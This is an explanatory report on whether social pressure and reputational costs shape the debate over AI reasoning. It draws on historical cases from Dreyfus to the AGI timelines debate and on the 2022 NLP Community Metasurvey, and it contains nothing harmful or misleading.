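# Social pressure and reputational cost in the dispute over whether AI models reason

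## What is disputed, and what counts as social pressure?

Researchers disagree about whether language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text that can also answer questions, write code and carry out tasks, can reason. Proponents hold that current models do, at least in some domains, while sceptics reject or doubt this. The dispute spans computer science, linguistics, psychology and philosophy, in both universities and companies. Some people on each side say they have lost standing, jobs or publications because of their view. If they are right, the harm extends beyond their careers, because the public record of what AI can do depends partly on who feels free to contribute to it.

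A language model is a large network of numerical connections, called weights. In the first stage of training, the network processes text from across the internet and predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. Later stages reward the model for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as the solution to an equation. Since 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers have also trained models to write intermediate text, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The companies call these systems reasoning models, but the name isn't evidence that they reason. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 about programmers who label code "UNDERSTAND" and then suppose that it understands. The Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) extends his complaint to the whole vocabulary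 of machine "thinking".

### Three claims that sound like one

The same essay describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion by "linking together intermediate steps that logically follow from each other". This definition is workable, but people who argue over whether models reason are often arguing about quite different claims.

"AI models reason" can mean three different things. The first is that a model solves problems that a person would need reasoning to solve. This is a claim about performance, and researchers usually test it with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring method. The second is that the model solves the problems by working through valid intermediate steps. This is a claim about process, and it is the reasoning claim in the strict sense. The third is that the model understands what the problem is about and why the steps work.

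A student who has memorised the answer key scores well without reasoning. A student can also divide fractions by turning the second one upside down and multiplying, which is a valid method, without understanding why it works. And a student who reasons well can still get the answer wrong, say by misreading the question. So neither a high score nor a low one settles whether a model reasons.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A general-purpose OpenAI model solved this question, known as the unit distance problem, in May 2026. Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a prominent critic of claims about machine reasoning, both accept the result but disagree about how the model reached it. "We are in wondrous times," Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine. Bubeck holds that "the model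 is reasoning like a human would". Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that such models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On his account, the chain of thought works like mumbling to jog one's memory, and the words need not mean anything as long as they make a good answer more likely.

Each man has some evidence for his view, but not enough. Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct intermediate text with incorrect or irrelevant text and found that performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. Another team found that between 30% and 60% of the "thinking steps" in several open models had minimal causal effect on the answers. These findings are good reasons not to read a chain of thought as a transcript, but weaker reasons to conclude that no valid steps take place, since the steps might happen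 inside the network without appearing in the text. The researchers Quanta interviewed also granted that negative findings, especially those from smaller open models, may not carry over to the newest systems. Bubeck invites doubters to read the chain of thought for the unit distance proof, but OpenAI released a rewritten summary, which two human experts prepared with the help of another OpenAI model. Readers can learn from such a summary that a valid argument exists, but not whether the model followed it.

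The same disagreement is easier to see in a much smaller puzzle. ConceptARC is a benchmark of 480 coloured-grid tasks. Each shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. In one task, the answer is the colour in the middle. A human participant gave that rule, and OpenAI's o3 gave it in more technical words. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 also produced the right grid, but its rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them in ascending order, and return the second smallest. These values are arbitrary numbers that stand for colours, so renumbering the colours could change which one Claude's rule picks, even though the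 colour in the middle would be the same.

A proponent can say that Claude reasoned, because it found a rule that fits every demonstration and applied it correctly, which is what reasoning from examples consists of. A sceptic can say that the task tested the concept "middle" and that Claude missed it. Beger and colleagues do not call such rules incorrect. They report that when o3 received the tasks as text, about 27% of its correct grids rested on unintended or wrong rules, against about 7% for humans. The human figure is less certain than it looks, because the team could not classify roughly 19% of the rules behind correct human answers. When o3 received the tasks as images, it stated the intended rule in 40% of them but produced the right grid in only 29%. A benchmark score can therefore overstate or understate a model's ability. The team tested no models newer than these three, which developers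 have since replaced.

Some of the disagreement about understanding concerns what the word "reasoning" should cover. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that some reasoning is a behaviour that can be learned by imitation, much as children learn it, and that understanding is useful for it but optional. On this view, language models reason without understanding, and their reasoning remains brittle as a result. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) grants that GPT-4 did very well on Raven's matrices, a standard visual test of abstract reasoning, and compares the model to a student who has seen many worked examples and matches new problems to the old format. But it also raises the question of whether a system without beliefs or intentions can "infer" anything at all. The two papers largely agree on what models lack but differ over whether a system can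 still count as a reasoner without it.

This matters for the social question because people can suffer for claims they did not make. Colleagues may treat someone who doubts that models understand as though she denied that they solve hard problems, and someone who reports a high score may be accused of believing in machine minds. Some people do overclaim, by stating that a system can do more than the evidence shows, or underclaim, by stating or implying that current systems can do less than they can. To judge whether either charge is unfair, one has to know which claim the accused person made.

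### Penalties for evidence and penalties for views

In this report, social pressure means rewards or penalties that colleagues or employers give people for their views, regardless of the quality of the evidence. A reputational cost is a loss of standing, work, funding or chances to publish that results from stating a view.

Social pressure and reputational cost can occur separately. Suppose a researcher announces that no language model will ever solve a certain class of problem, and a year later one does. Her colleagues now trust her forecasts less. Her reputation has suffered because she was wrong, not because of social pressure. Or suppose a company promotes the staff who say what its leaders like to hear. That is social pressure, even though the company has punished nobody.

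Science needs to penalize bad evidence, and peer review, in which a journal or conference asks specialists to judge a paper before accepting it, exists largely to do this. Much AI research first appears as a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review, so much of the judging also happens in public and without an editor. A harsh verdict in either setting does not show that anyone was punished for their views.

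*Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) defines scientific censorship as obstructing ideas "for reasons other than low scientific quality". It separates hard censorship, where an authority such as a university or journal blocks an idea, from soft censorship, which works through ostracism, damage to reputation, and double standards in hiring, funding and publishing. Soft censorship is difficult to identify because it resembles ordinary rejection. Criteria such as novelty and "fit" are vague, and a reviewer who dislikes a conclusion can nearly always find a flaw, often without noticing that the dislike prompted the search. The same vagueness lets someone who wrote a poor paper sincerely believe that critics suppressed it. To settle a single case, one would need to see how reviewers treated the same paper with the opposite result.

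Sometimes researchers can construct that comparison. Clark and colleagues describe work by Stephen Ceci and others on ethics boards, the committees that approve studies on people. The boards were more likely to reject proposals to test for discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals to test for discrimination against women and minorities. They gave respectable reasons, such as small samples, but applied them inconsistently. A similar test here would use two papers with the same models, problems and statistics, one concluding that the models reason and the other that they do not. If reviewers demanded newer models and larger samples from only one paper, they would probably be objecting to its conclusion.

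Unequal scrutiny can be innocent, because a reviewer who has seen strong evidence for one conclusion may reasonably ask more of a paper that contradicts it. It becomes suspicious when it is greater than the difference in prior evidence justifies, but in this dispute the two camps also disagree about the prior evidence. Clark and colleagues write mainly about findings that people consider morally harmful, and some of these researchers work for organisations that campaign for free expression in universities. Their test for a double standard applies to the reasoning dispute, but their view of how common suppression is may not.

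Fear of penalties is also a separate matter. Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, surveyed 470 professors about ten controversial conclusions, most of them concerning race, sex or gender. The questionnaire listed "normal scientific criticism" as one possible response to a colleague, separately from ostracism, public shaming, or refusing to publish work regardless of its merits. Most respondents opposed punishing peers on moral grounds, yet almost all worried about social sanctions if they stated their own beliefs. A punitive minority may be enough to justify the worry, or the professors may have misjudged one another. Only about a tenth of those invited took part, and the survey did not cover AI, but it shows why reports of fear cannot by themselves establish that penalties are common.

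### How a field can misread itself

Social scientists call that kind of misjudgement pluralistic ignorance, a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most members believe. In a well-known example, students at an American university thought they were more uncomfortable with campus drinking habits than the average student was, which cannot be true of the average student. Such a mistake can also change the group's actual opinion. Over one semester, the male students' attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly imagined.

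Preference falsification, unlike pluralistic ignorance, requires people to lie. The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term for publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of expected penalties. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, describes a private preference as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures". In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. A regime can then seem unshakeable until a small event makes the opposition look a little larger and support for the regime collapses. If anything similar happens in science, an abrupt change in what researchers say need not mean an abrupt change in what they think, though it might also mean that new evidence arrived.

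The spiral of silence is a theory of how such a situation reinforces itself. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German researcher on public opinion, developed it from a puzzle in the 1965 West German election. According to AURA Lab's *Spiral of Silence*, the two main parties stayed about even in voting intentions while expectations about the winner changed sharply. She attributed this to changes in how people perceived the climate of opinion. In her theory, people who sense that they are outnumbered say less, others take their silence for agreement, and the apparent majority grows.

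Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term "boundary work" for the way scientists attribute selected qualities to science to set it apart from rivals. His example, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, presented science as empirical and useful when the rival was religion, and as abstract and theoretical when the rival was engineering. Scientists can also use boundary work to keep authority and resources to themselves, by labelling competitors "pseudo" or "amateur". Gieryn expected to find boundary work in quarrels between specialties within science too.

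Both sides of this dispute have engaged in what Gieryn calls boundary-work, by questioning whether the other side is doing science. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that claiming abilities for models in advance, because the claims might come true eventually, is "not science. That is investment." Bubeck said that he would put the word "scientific" in "big, big air quotes" when describing critical papers from the summer of 2025. Both also had technical arguments. Bubeck, for example, attributed one well-known negative result to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Calling their remarks boundary-work therefore describes the tactics of the dispute and leaves its merits open. In Gieryn's account of early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists kept phrenologists, who read character from bumps on the skull, out of lecture halls and learned societies. The anatomists had professional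 interests in doing so, but they were also right that the bumps don't reveal character.

### What unequal speaking does to a debate

Silence could make an evenly divided field look lopsided. In a hypothetical field of 50 proponents and 50 sceptics, each proponent speaks in public with probability 0.6 and each sceptic with probability 0.2. On average, 30 proponents and 10 sceptics speak, so someone who judges the field by its public debate would conclude that it is split 75% to 25% in favour of the proponents. If the probabilities were reversed, the same field would appear to be 75% sceptical.

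If a share *s* of the field are proponents, and proponents speak with probability *p* and sceptics with probability *q*, the visible share of proponents is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*). For a given *s*, this depends only on the ratio of *p* to *q*.

| Proponents and sceptics in private | Chance of speaking (proponents, sceptics) | Voices heard | Visible split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.6, 0.2 | 30 and 10 | 75% to 25% |
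| 50 and 50 | 0.2, 0.6 | 10 and 30 | 25% to 75% |
| 50 and 50 | 0.2, 0.2 | 10 and 10 | 50% to 50% |
| 40 and 60 | 0.6, 0.2 | 24 and 12 | 67% to 33% |

In the third row, everyone is equally reluctant to speak, so fewer people do, but the visible split is still accurate. Evidence that many researchers hold back therefore does not show that the visible split misrepresents what researchers think. In the fourth row, a private minority looks like a two-thirds majority. With these probabilities, proponents would look like the majority if they made up more than a quarter of the field.

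In Noelle-Neumann's spiral, what people hear in the first round affects who speaks in the second. Suppose proponents hear 30 voices against 10 and grow bolder, speaking with probability 0.7, while sceptics drop to 0.1. Now 35 proponents and 5 sceptics speak, and the field looks 87.5% convinced, although nobody has changed their mind. Preference falsification skews the count further. If 10 of the 40 silent sceptics in the original example profess the proponents' view, listeners hear 40 voices against 10.

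These numbers are invented, and the calculation does not show why one side speaks more. Fear could produce these figures, but so could having a product to sell, an employer who forbids interviews, or more interest in the subject. Those explanations also need evidence.

### Four signs

A lopsided debate can have so many causes that a case for social pressure needs more specific evidence. Four kinds would help, and each must count equally whichever camp it favours.

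1. A gap between private and public statements. Anonymous surveys, confidential interviews and internal messages can reveal one. Anecdotes about what "everyone says in private" are much weaker, because the person telling them chose which conversations to remember.

2. A misjudged consensus. A survey can ask researchers for their own view and then add a meta-question, which asks them to predict how other respondents will answer. A large error shows that the field misreads itself. It does not show that anyone was afraid, since people also misjudge opinion when they listen mostly to the loudest colleagues.

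3. Stricter scrutiny of one side's results. The best evidence compares papers of similar quality with opposite conclusions. A fierce attack on a single paper shows little until one knows whether the criticisms were correct and whether the same critics let similar faults pass elsewhere.

4. Documented sanctions, such as a dismissal, a withdrawn invitation or a blocked publication, with some record of the reason. One such case proves that a penalty can happen, and says little about how often it does. Employers also tend to give a different reason from the one the employee gives, so both accounts need checking against whatever documents survive.

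## Did earlier disputes about machine intelligence carry social costs?

Some people who argued about machine intelligence in earlier decades say they suffered for their views. It is now possible to check who was right about what in most of these disputes.

### Hubert Dreyfus and the lunch table

In the 1960s most AI researchers worked on programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, an approach now called symbolic AI. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted in 1957 that a program would be the world chess champion within ten years. Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell led an AI programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND recruited Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, to evaluate the programme.

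In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus found the same pattern in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Researchers had early success with simple problems and then ran into mounting difficulty. He attributed this to three human abilities that rule-following programs lack: keeping things at the edge of awareness, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He argued that significant progress on tasks that need these abilities would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the brain. His book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) extended the argument to the assumptions behind the field, such as the idea that all knowledge can take the form of rules.

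Paul Armer, who had hired Dreyfus at RAND and expected an impartial review, delayed the paper but eventually published it, having decided that disliking a conclusion was no reason to hold it back. Simon called it "garbage" and resented seeing RAND's name on it. Dreyfus recalled that his AI colleagues at MIT "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, said their behavior "was not the way to treat a human being". He disagreed with Dreyfus's position but made a point of eating with him in public.

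Both men were speaking from memory, years later. Weizenbaum's account is the better evidence, because he had no interest in making Dreyfus look like a martyr. It describes ostracism, one of the forms of soft censorship that Clark and colleagues list. The coldness also lasted. Dreyfus wrote that the MIT AI Lab, which Marvin Minsky had co-founded, "reversed Minsky's attitude toward me" in March 1986, when its director, Patrick Winston, let graduate students invite Dreyfus to speak. But Dreyfus's career survived. He moved to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1968 and became a prominent philosopher there.

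The written record is harder to classify as evidence of social costs. Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, answered Dreyfus in a long memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". He wrote that he did not care whether Dreyfus believed machines would play chess, but it bothered him that people praised Dreyfus's papers because they liked the conclusions and ignored the quality of the arguments.

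Much of the memo does deal with evidence. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener as saying that chess machines could match textbook master play into the middle game. Papert pointed out that Dreyfus left out the next sentence, where Wiener said that when the machines go wrong "they will go very wrong". Papert also disputed Dreyfus's claim that checkers can be "completely calculated" and chess cannot. Suppose a position offers about 7 legal moves in checkers and 30 in chess. Looking *n* moves ahead then means examining 7ⁿ sequences in checkers and 30ⁿ in chess. For six moves, that is about 118,000 sequences against 729 million. The gap is huge, but it is still a difference of degree. A computer that can search ten moves ahead in checkers can search between five and six in chess, and a faster one can search further in both.

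The memo is also contemptuous. Papert compared Dreyfus unfavourably with his "maiden Aunt Agatha", who at least gave honest reasons for thinking machines could never be like her. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play "even amateur chess", so Papert arranged for him to play Richard Greenblatt's program at MIT, which beat him. A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the game next to Dreyfus's sentence. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. Papert called the story a "debating point".

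Dreyfus had himself compared the field to alchemy, written that its optimism "borders on self-delusion", and accused Simon of giving a misleading impression of progress in chess. Simon told him that people bitten by his "sharp-toothed prose" were likely to bite back. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the shunning was a penalty for his view and how much was anger at being called deluded or dishonest. The reception of an equally rude paper praising AI would help separate the two, but nobody seems to have written one.

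People have lately been retelling the story as one about a prophet whom the experts punished. Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, object that computers have since done most of what Dreyfus thought they could not. They admire Papert, but they are right on this point. Dreyfus was right about the timetable, since no computer beat a reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997, and right that hand-written rules would not capture everyday perception and language. He was wrong to think that digital computers themselves were the obstacle, since the systems that now translate and recognise faces run on digital computers and learn from data. Papert had asked in 1968 whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better, a question Dreyfus had not considered.

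In 2007 Dreyfus said, "I figure I won and it's over." Five years later, neural networks began a series of successes that led to today's language models.

### An insider says something similar

Drew McDermott, the computer scientist who complained about code labelled "UNDERSTAND", also told AI researchers that they were fooling themselves. There is no sign that anyone shunned him for it.

That complaint is the best-known passage of his 1976 article. The blog post *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces McDermott's remedy from a later paper by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell. The programmer should call the program's main loop "G0034" and see whether he can still convince himself or anyone else that it implements some part of understanding. The test works because a meaningless name leaves only the program's behaviour as evidence. The same worry about borrowed words returned in the 2020s, in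 the dispute over whether a system trained only on the form of language can learn meaning.

According to Jocelyn Ireson-Paine's summary, written 33 years later, McDermott's article also complains about the researcher who lists the faults of version I of a program and then behaves as though he had written version II. This discourages everyone else from working on the problem, because it appears to be solved.

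McDermott (1976) admitted in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* that he had criticised his colleagues "very harshly". He added that most of them were responsible people, but that "to say anything good about anyone is beyond the scope of this paper". The article appeared in a bulletin for AI researchers. McDermott went on to a long career at Yale, and people in the field still cite him with affection.

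One reason for the difference must be that McDermott was an AI researcher himself. He wrote programs, admitted to the mistakes he was mocking, and said he wanted to keep AI credible. He also claimed less than Dreyfus, who thought the main line of research had reached its limits. McDermott thought researchers should describe their work more carefully, which a field can accept without changing the direction of its research. The contrast fits the idea that insiders may say things outsiders may not, but it doesn't show this, since the two criticisms also differed. It does show that AI researchers in the 1970s could tolerate, and even enjoy, a sharp attack on overclaiming.

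McDermott's point about names still holds. He was not predicting that machines would fail to understand, and a program called G0034 might understand perfectly well.

### The case against neural networks

The next dispute was between two groups of researchers trying to build intelligent machines. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learns from examples. The most basic version multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that such machines cannot compute certain simple functions.

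The standard example is "exclusive or", where the machine should output "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The machine must output "no" when both inputs are off, so *t* can't be negative. It must output "yes" when only the first is on, so *a* > *t*, and when only the second is on, so *b* > *t*. But then *a* + *b* > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so any weights that meet these conditions also make it output "yes" when both are on, which is wrong.

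A network with a second layer can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One unit fires when at least one input is on, another fires when both are, and a final unit fires if the first does and the second does not. In 1969 researchers had no well-known method for training such networks. Minsky and Papert judged that extending the perceptron in this direction would probably be "sterile", but they presented this as an intuition, and their proofs did not rule out networks with more layers.

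Many people nevertheless came to believe that *Perceptrons* had proved that neural networks could make no further progress and that researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, calls this the "official" reading and argues that the mathematics did not require it. People who worked in the area interpreted the same proofs in various ways. According to Olazaran, the official reading took hold because it gave legitimacy to symbolic AI, which was becoming an institution with its own authority structure and system for allocating resources. Olazaran also finds that the official history changed again after neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

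He interviewed and corresponded with participants for his doctoral thesis on the same history, so his account rests on more than one camp's memories. Papert, who was on the winning side in 1969, complained in his essay *One AI or Many?* that the standard history gave him a role in a "romantic story" with "fairytale resonances". He also conceded there that some hostility lay behind the research for *Perceptrons*, partly because he and Minsky thought money and effort were being wasted on neural networks.

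That is an admission of motive, but a scientist who thinks a rival programme wastes money may be right, and he should say so and offer proofs. The decline also had other causes. A commenter on the essay *The perceptron controversy* argues that the hardware of the time would have held neural networks back anyway. Early computers reused one small piece of expensive silicon for every operation, while a network built in hardware needs many units and connections at once. If that's right, a kinder reception in 1969 might have brought more papers and better theory, but not today's systems twenty years early.

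The evidence of unequal treatment is more direct for the 2000s, when other statistical methods had overtaken both symbolic AI and neural networks in machine learning. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, gave examples in his award lecture. A leading conference rejected his paper on deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, because it had already accepted one on that subject. A reviewer told Bengio that neural networks had no place at a machine learning conference. Another reviewer rejected a paper by LeCun, whose system beat the best existing results, because the system had learned everything and so the paper taught nothing about computer vision, in the reviewer's view.

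LeCun's example comes closest to showing that a researcher was penalised for a view, since by Hinton's account the reviewer accepted the result and still rejected the paper. That decision could be defended if the purpose of a vision conference is to understand vision, because a system that performs well without explaining anything may not belong there. Researchers now have much the same argument about performance and understanding in language models. The larger weakness is that these are the victors' recollections, told at an event celebrating their victory. An outsider would want to read the reviews and know how many weak neural network papers the same reviewers rejected for good reasons.

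In 2012 a network from Hinton's group won a major image-recognition competition by a wide margin, and the exclusion soon ended. The language models in the present dispute are neural networks with many layers. Minsky and Papert's theorems are still true, but their intuition about multi-layer networks was wrong.

### When "AGI" was a fringe term

"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually means AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997. According to TIME, Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2002 and popularised it with Ben Goertzel, his former boss. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google.

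Legg has said that talking about AGI in the early 2000s would put a person on the "lunatic fringe", a phrase the host of Google DeepMind's podcast used when introducing him. Yet human-level intelligence was the field's original aim. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2018 that this goal had probably attracted most researchers to AI in its first sixty years. But speaking as though the goal might be within reach had become disreputable. Simon's generation had done so and been wrong, and researchers who had lived through the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after broken promises, had practical reasons to keep their distance from anyone who sounded similar.

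This is thin evidence of social pressure. "Lunatic fringe" is one man's description of a general attitude, and the story now makes him look good. He gives no example of a rejected paper, lost job or withdrawn invitation. Still, his description is believable, and it shows that a proponent's view could carry a stigma in computer science not long ago. If there was a social cost, it was probably the kind that goes unrecorded, such as students choosing a safer topic.

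Legg's forecasts are recorded in writing, though the attitude towards them is not. At the end of 2011 he gave a probability distribution for human-level AGI with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. He also expected that within eight years there would be a "proto-AGI", a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By the end of 2019 separate learned systems could do most of these things, but no single system combined them all. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports a more recent interview in which he gave even odds that by 2028 an artificial agent will handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. He expected AI to cover the full range of human cognition three to six years after that.

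Proto-AGI arrived later than he predicted, and the date of his main forecast has not yet passed. He has already been proved right on a more modest point, that AGI was a reasonable thing for a computer scientist to work on.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In 2019 Jessica Taylor made the opposite complaint in an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam". Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued that social and financial pressures were pushing people, including those who worried about AI, to expect AGI too soon.

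The mechanism Taylor describes starts with money, because a project that promises quick results raises more than one that does not. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union put 1.3 billion euros into the project, but it never produced the simulation. Fear of a rival can also attract funding. When Japan announced an ambitious AI programme in 1982, some American computer scientists exaggerated the threat to get more money from their own government, as colleagues of theirs later said privately.

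If an organisation expects AGI within twenty years but keeps its reasons secret because they might help somebody build it, nobody can check the forecast. Taylor wrote that a well-regarded person in the field had discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments, on the grounds that thinking them through might speed up AI development.

Finally, Taylor argued that the field's norms about who may criticise protected optimistic stories. In 2018 Gary Marcus, a psychologist who criticised deep learning, wrote on Twitter that Bengio now seemed to share his doubts. Zachary Lipton, a professor of machine learning, asked where Marcus's own solutions were. LeCun said that he and others had long been saying the same thing but were trying to do something about it. A DeepMind researcher suggested that Marcus submit papers to conferences instead of writing for the New Yorker. Taylor replied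 that a criticism can be correct even if the critic has nothing better to offer. In her view, if only people with an alternative may criticise a plan for building AGI, every permitted criticism comes with a new reason to expect AGI. She compared all this to the treatment of Dreyfus and thought that most of the distortion was unconscious.

Readers replied at length, and the best replies weakened the comparison with Dreyfus. The AI researchers of the 1960s thought Dreyfus was wrong, whereas Marcus's critics mostly agreed with him that deep learning did not yet reason, but objected to his claiming credit for noticing. Lipton joined the discussion to say that Taylor had quoted him slightly out of context, and that he was considerably more sceptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon. Taylor added a correction.

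Other readers thought the pressure favored long timelines. Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Brooks had all said publicly that AGI was far off, and one commenter wrote that the field saw long timelines as scientifically respectable and short ones as hype. Another pointed out that the safest position for someone seeking funding was that AGI was remote but narrower uses of AI would be profound. The blogger Scott Alexander thought one could write an equally persuasive essay to prove a bias towards long timelines, or towards almost anything. He also objected to calling unconscious bias a "scam". Taylor answered that pressures towards long timelines could be added to the model, and that she had written about the pressure towards short ones because it seemed important.

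Alexander's objection is a serious problem for any argument of this type. Taylor showed that people had incentives to predict AGI soon, but the overall bias depends on how these compare with the incentives to predict it late, and she measured neither. Her best evidence of pressure is the request that she keep quiet, which is a single anecdote about an unnamed person. It still describes a real problem, because if the people with the strongest arguments for a forecast won't publish them, nobody can publish a rebuttal.

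Taylor herself seems to have received criticism rather than punishment. Some readers who disagreed with her nominated the essay for a list of the year's best, while another recommended leaving it out. Later developments have mostly supported the views of the people she suspected. She had allowed that AGI might arrive within twenty years, but saw no merit in the technical arguments that it would come soon. AI then advanced much faster than most sceptics expected. Six years later, one commenter returned to the discussion to say that she had been "way too bearish" and that the boosters of 2019, whatever their incentives, had been "directionally correct".

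### Who paid, and who was right

Which view was penalised changed with the balance of power in the field. Dreyfus was a sceptic when symbolic AI researchers were confident and well funded. The neural network researchers believed in an approach that funders and reviewers had written off. Legg's generation faced the caution that followed earlier failures. By 2019, people in a single discussion could disagree about whether the respectable view was that AGI was near or far away, and each side could give examples.

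How each person was treated was a poor guide to whether they were right. Dreyfus's colleagues shunned him when he was right about Simon's timetable but wrong about digital computers. The researchers whose neural network papers received dismissive reviews were right about the method. McDermott was also right, and apparently suffered no social penalty.

These cases probably make outcasts look wiser than they usually are. Hinton could tell an audience about his rejected papers because neural networks had succeeded, and people retell Dreyfus's story because they want a precedent for doubting AI now. A researcher who lost friends or funding in 1975 over an idea that failed had no similar chance to tell the story.

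## What do researchers believe, and what do they think their colleagues believe?

Accounts of past disputes come from people who had notable experiences to report. A survey can also reach researchers who lost no friends and never gave an award lecture. If it asks respondents to estimate their colleagues' views as well as give their own, it can show whether researchers misjudge what others in their field believe.

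The most useful survey of this kind is the NLP Community Metasurvey, which asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, what they thought about 32 contested statements. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and respondents had in mind models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM.

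The idea came from the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who had surveyed their own profession. They suspected that received wisdom in a field may rest on "what most people think most people think". Michael and colleagues worried about the practical effects. A young researcher might drop a topic she considers important because she expects reviewers to dismiss it. If she has misjudged the reviewers, the field loses her work even though nobody has penalised her.

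### Who answered, and how

For each statement, respondents chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". The team offered no neutral option because they wanted people to take a side. Respondents who couldn't could answer instead that the question was ill-posed, that they didn't know enough, or that they preferred not to say. These answers were fairly rare, and the published percentages exclude them.

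In the meta-questions that followed, respondents predicted what share of the target group would agree at least weakly with each statement, choosing from five bands: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100%. To average the predictions, the team counted each band as its midpoint, so a guess of 0–20% became 10%.

The survey targeted everyone who had written or co-written at least two papers in the previous three years for the conferences and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. About 6,300 people qualified. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to this group. The results cover only those 327, about 5% of the target group.

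These 327 people were not a random sample. Academics made up 73% of them and people in industry 22%. The share working in the United States was 58%, compared with 35% of ACL members, and the share working in China was 3%, compared with 9%. The team wrote to the ACL mailing list, posted in Slack channels, personally invited 568 senior authors and handed out stickers at a conference in Dublin, but the largest group of respondents, 37%, had heard of the survey through Twitter. Michael and colleagues think Twitter was probably one of the largest sources of bias. They add that Twitter users are useful to survey if researchers form their picture of the field there.

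### What the field got wrong about itself

Researchers misjudged their colleagues' views most on scaling, which means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters with known methods. Only 17% of respondents agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. On average, respondents predicted that 47% would agree.

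| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling can solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| A text-only model could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Text-only tests can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
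| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |

Respondents also underestimated support for the main alternatives to scaling. Half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of language structure based on linguistic theory, and 51% thought that some problems would require strong "inductive biases", which are assumptions that experts build into a system before it learns. Sixty-one percent expected at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 to draw clear inspiration from recent decades of research in linguistics or cognitive science. On average, respondents' estimates of support for each view were 12 to 19 percentage points too low.

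In 2022, most researchers doubted that scaling would be enough, so any who felt alone in that doubt were badly mistaken about their colleagues.

Results were quite different for the item closest to the present dispute. Respondents were asked whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". They split almost evenly, with 51% agreeing, and had predicted that 49% would. When the model could also learn from images and other data, 67% agreed.

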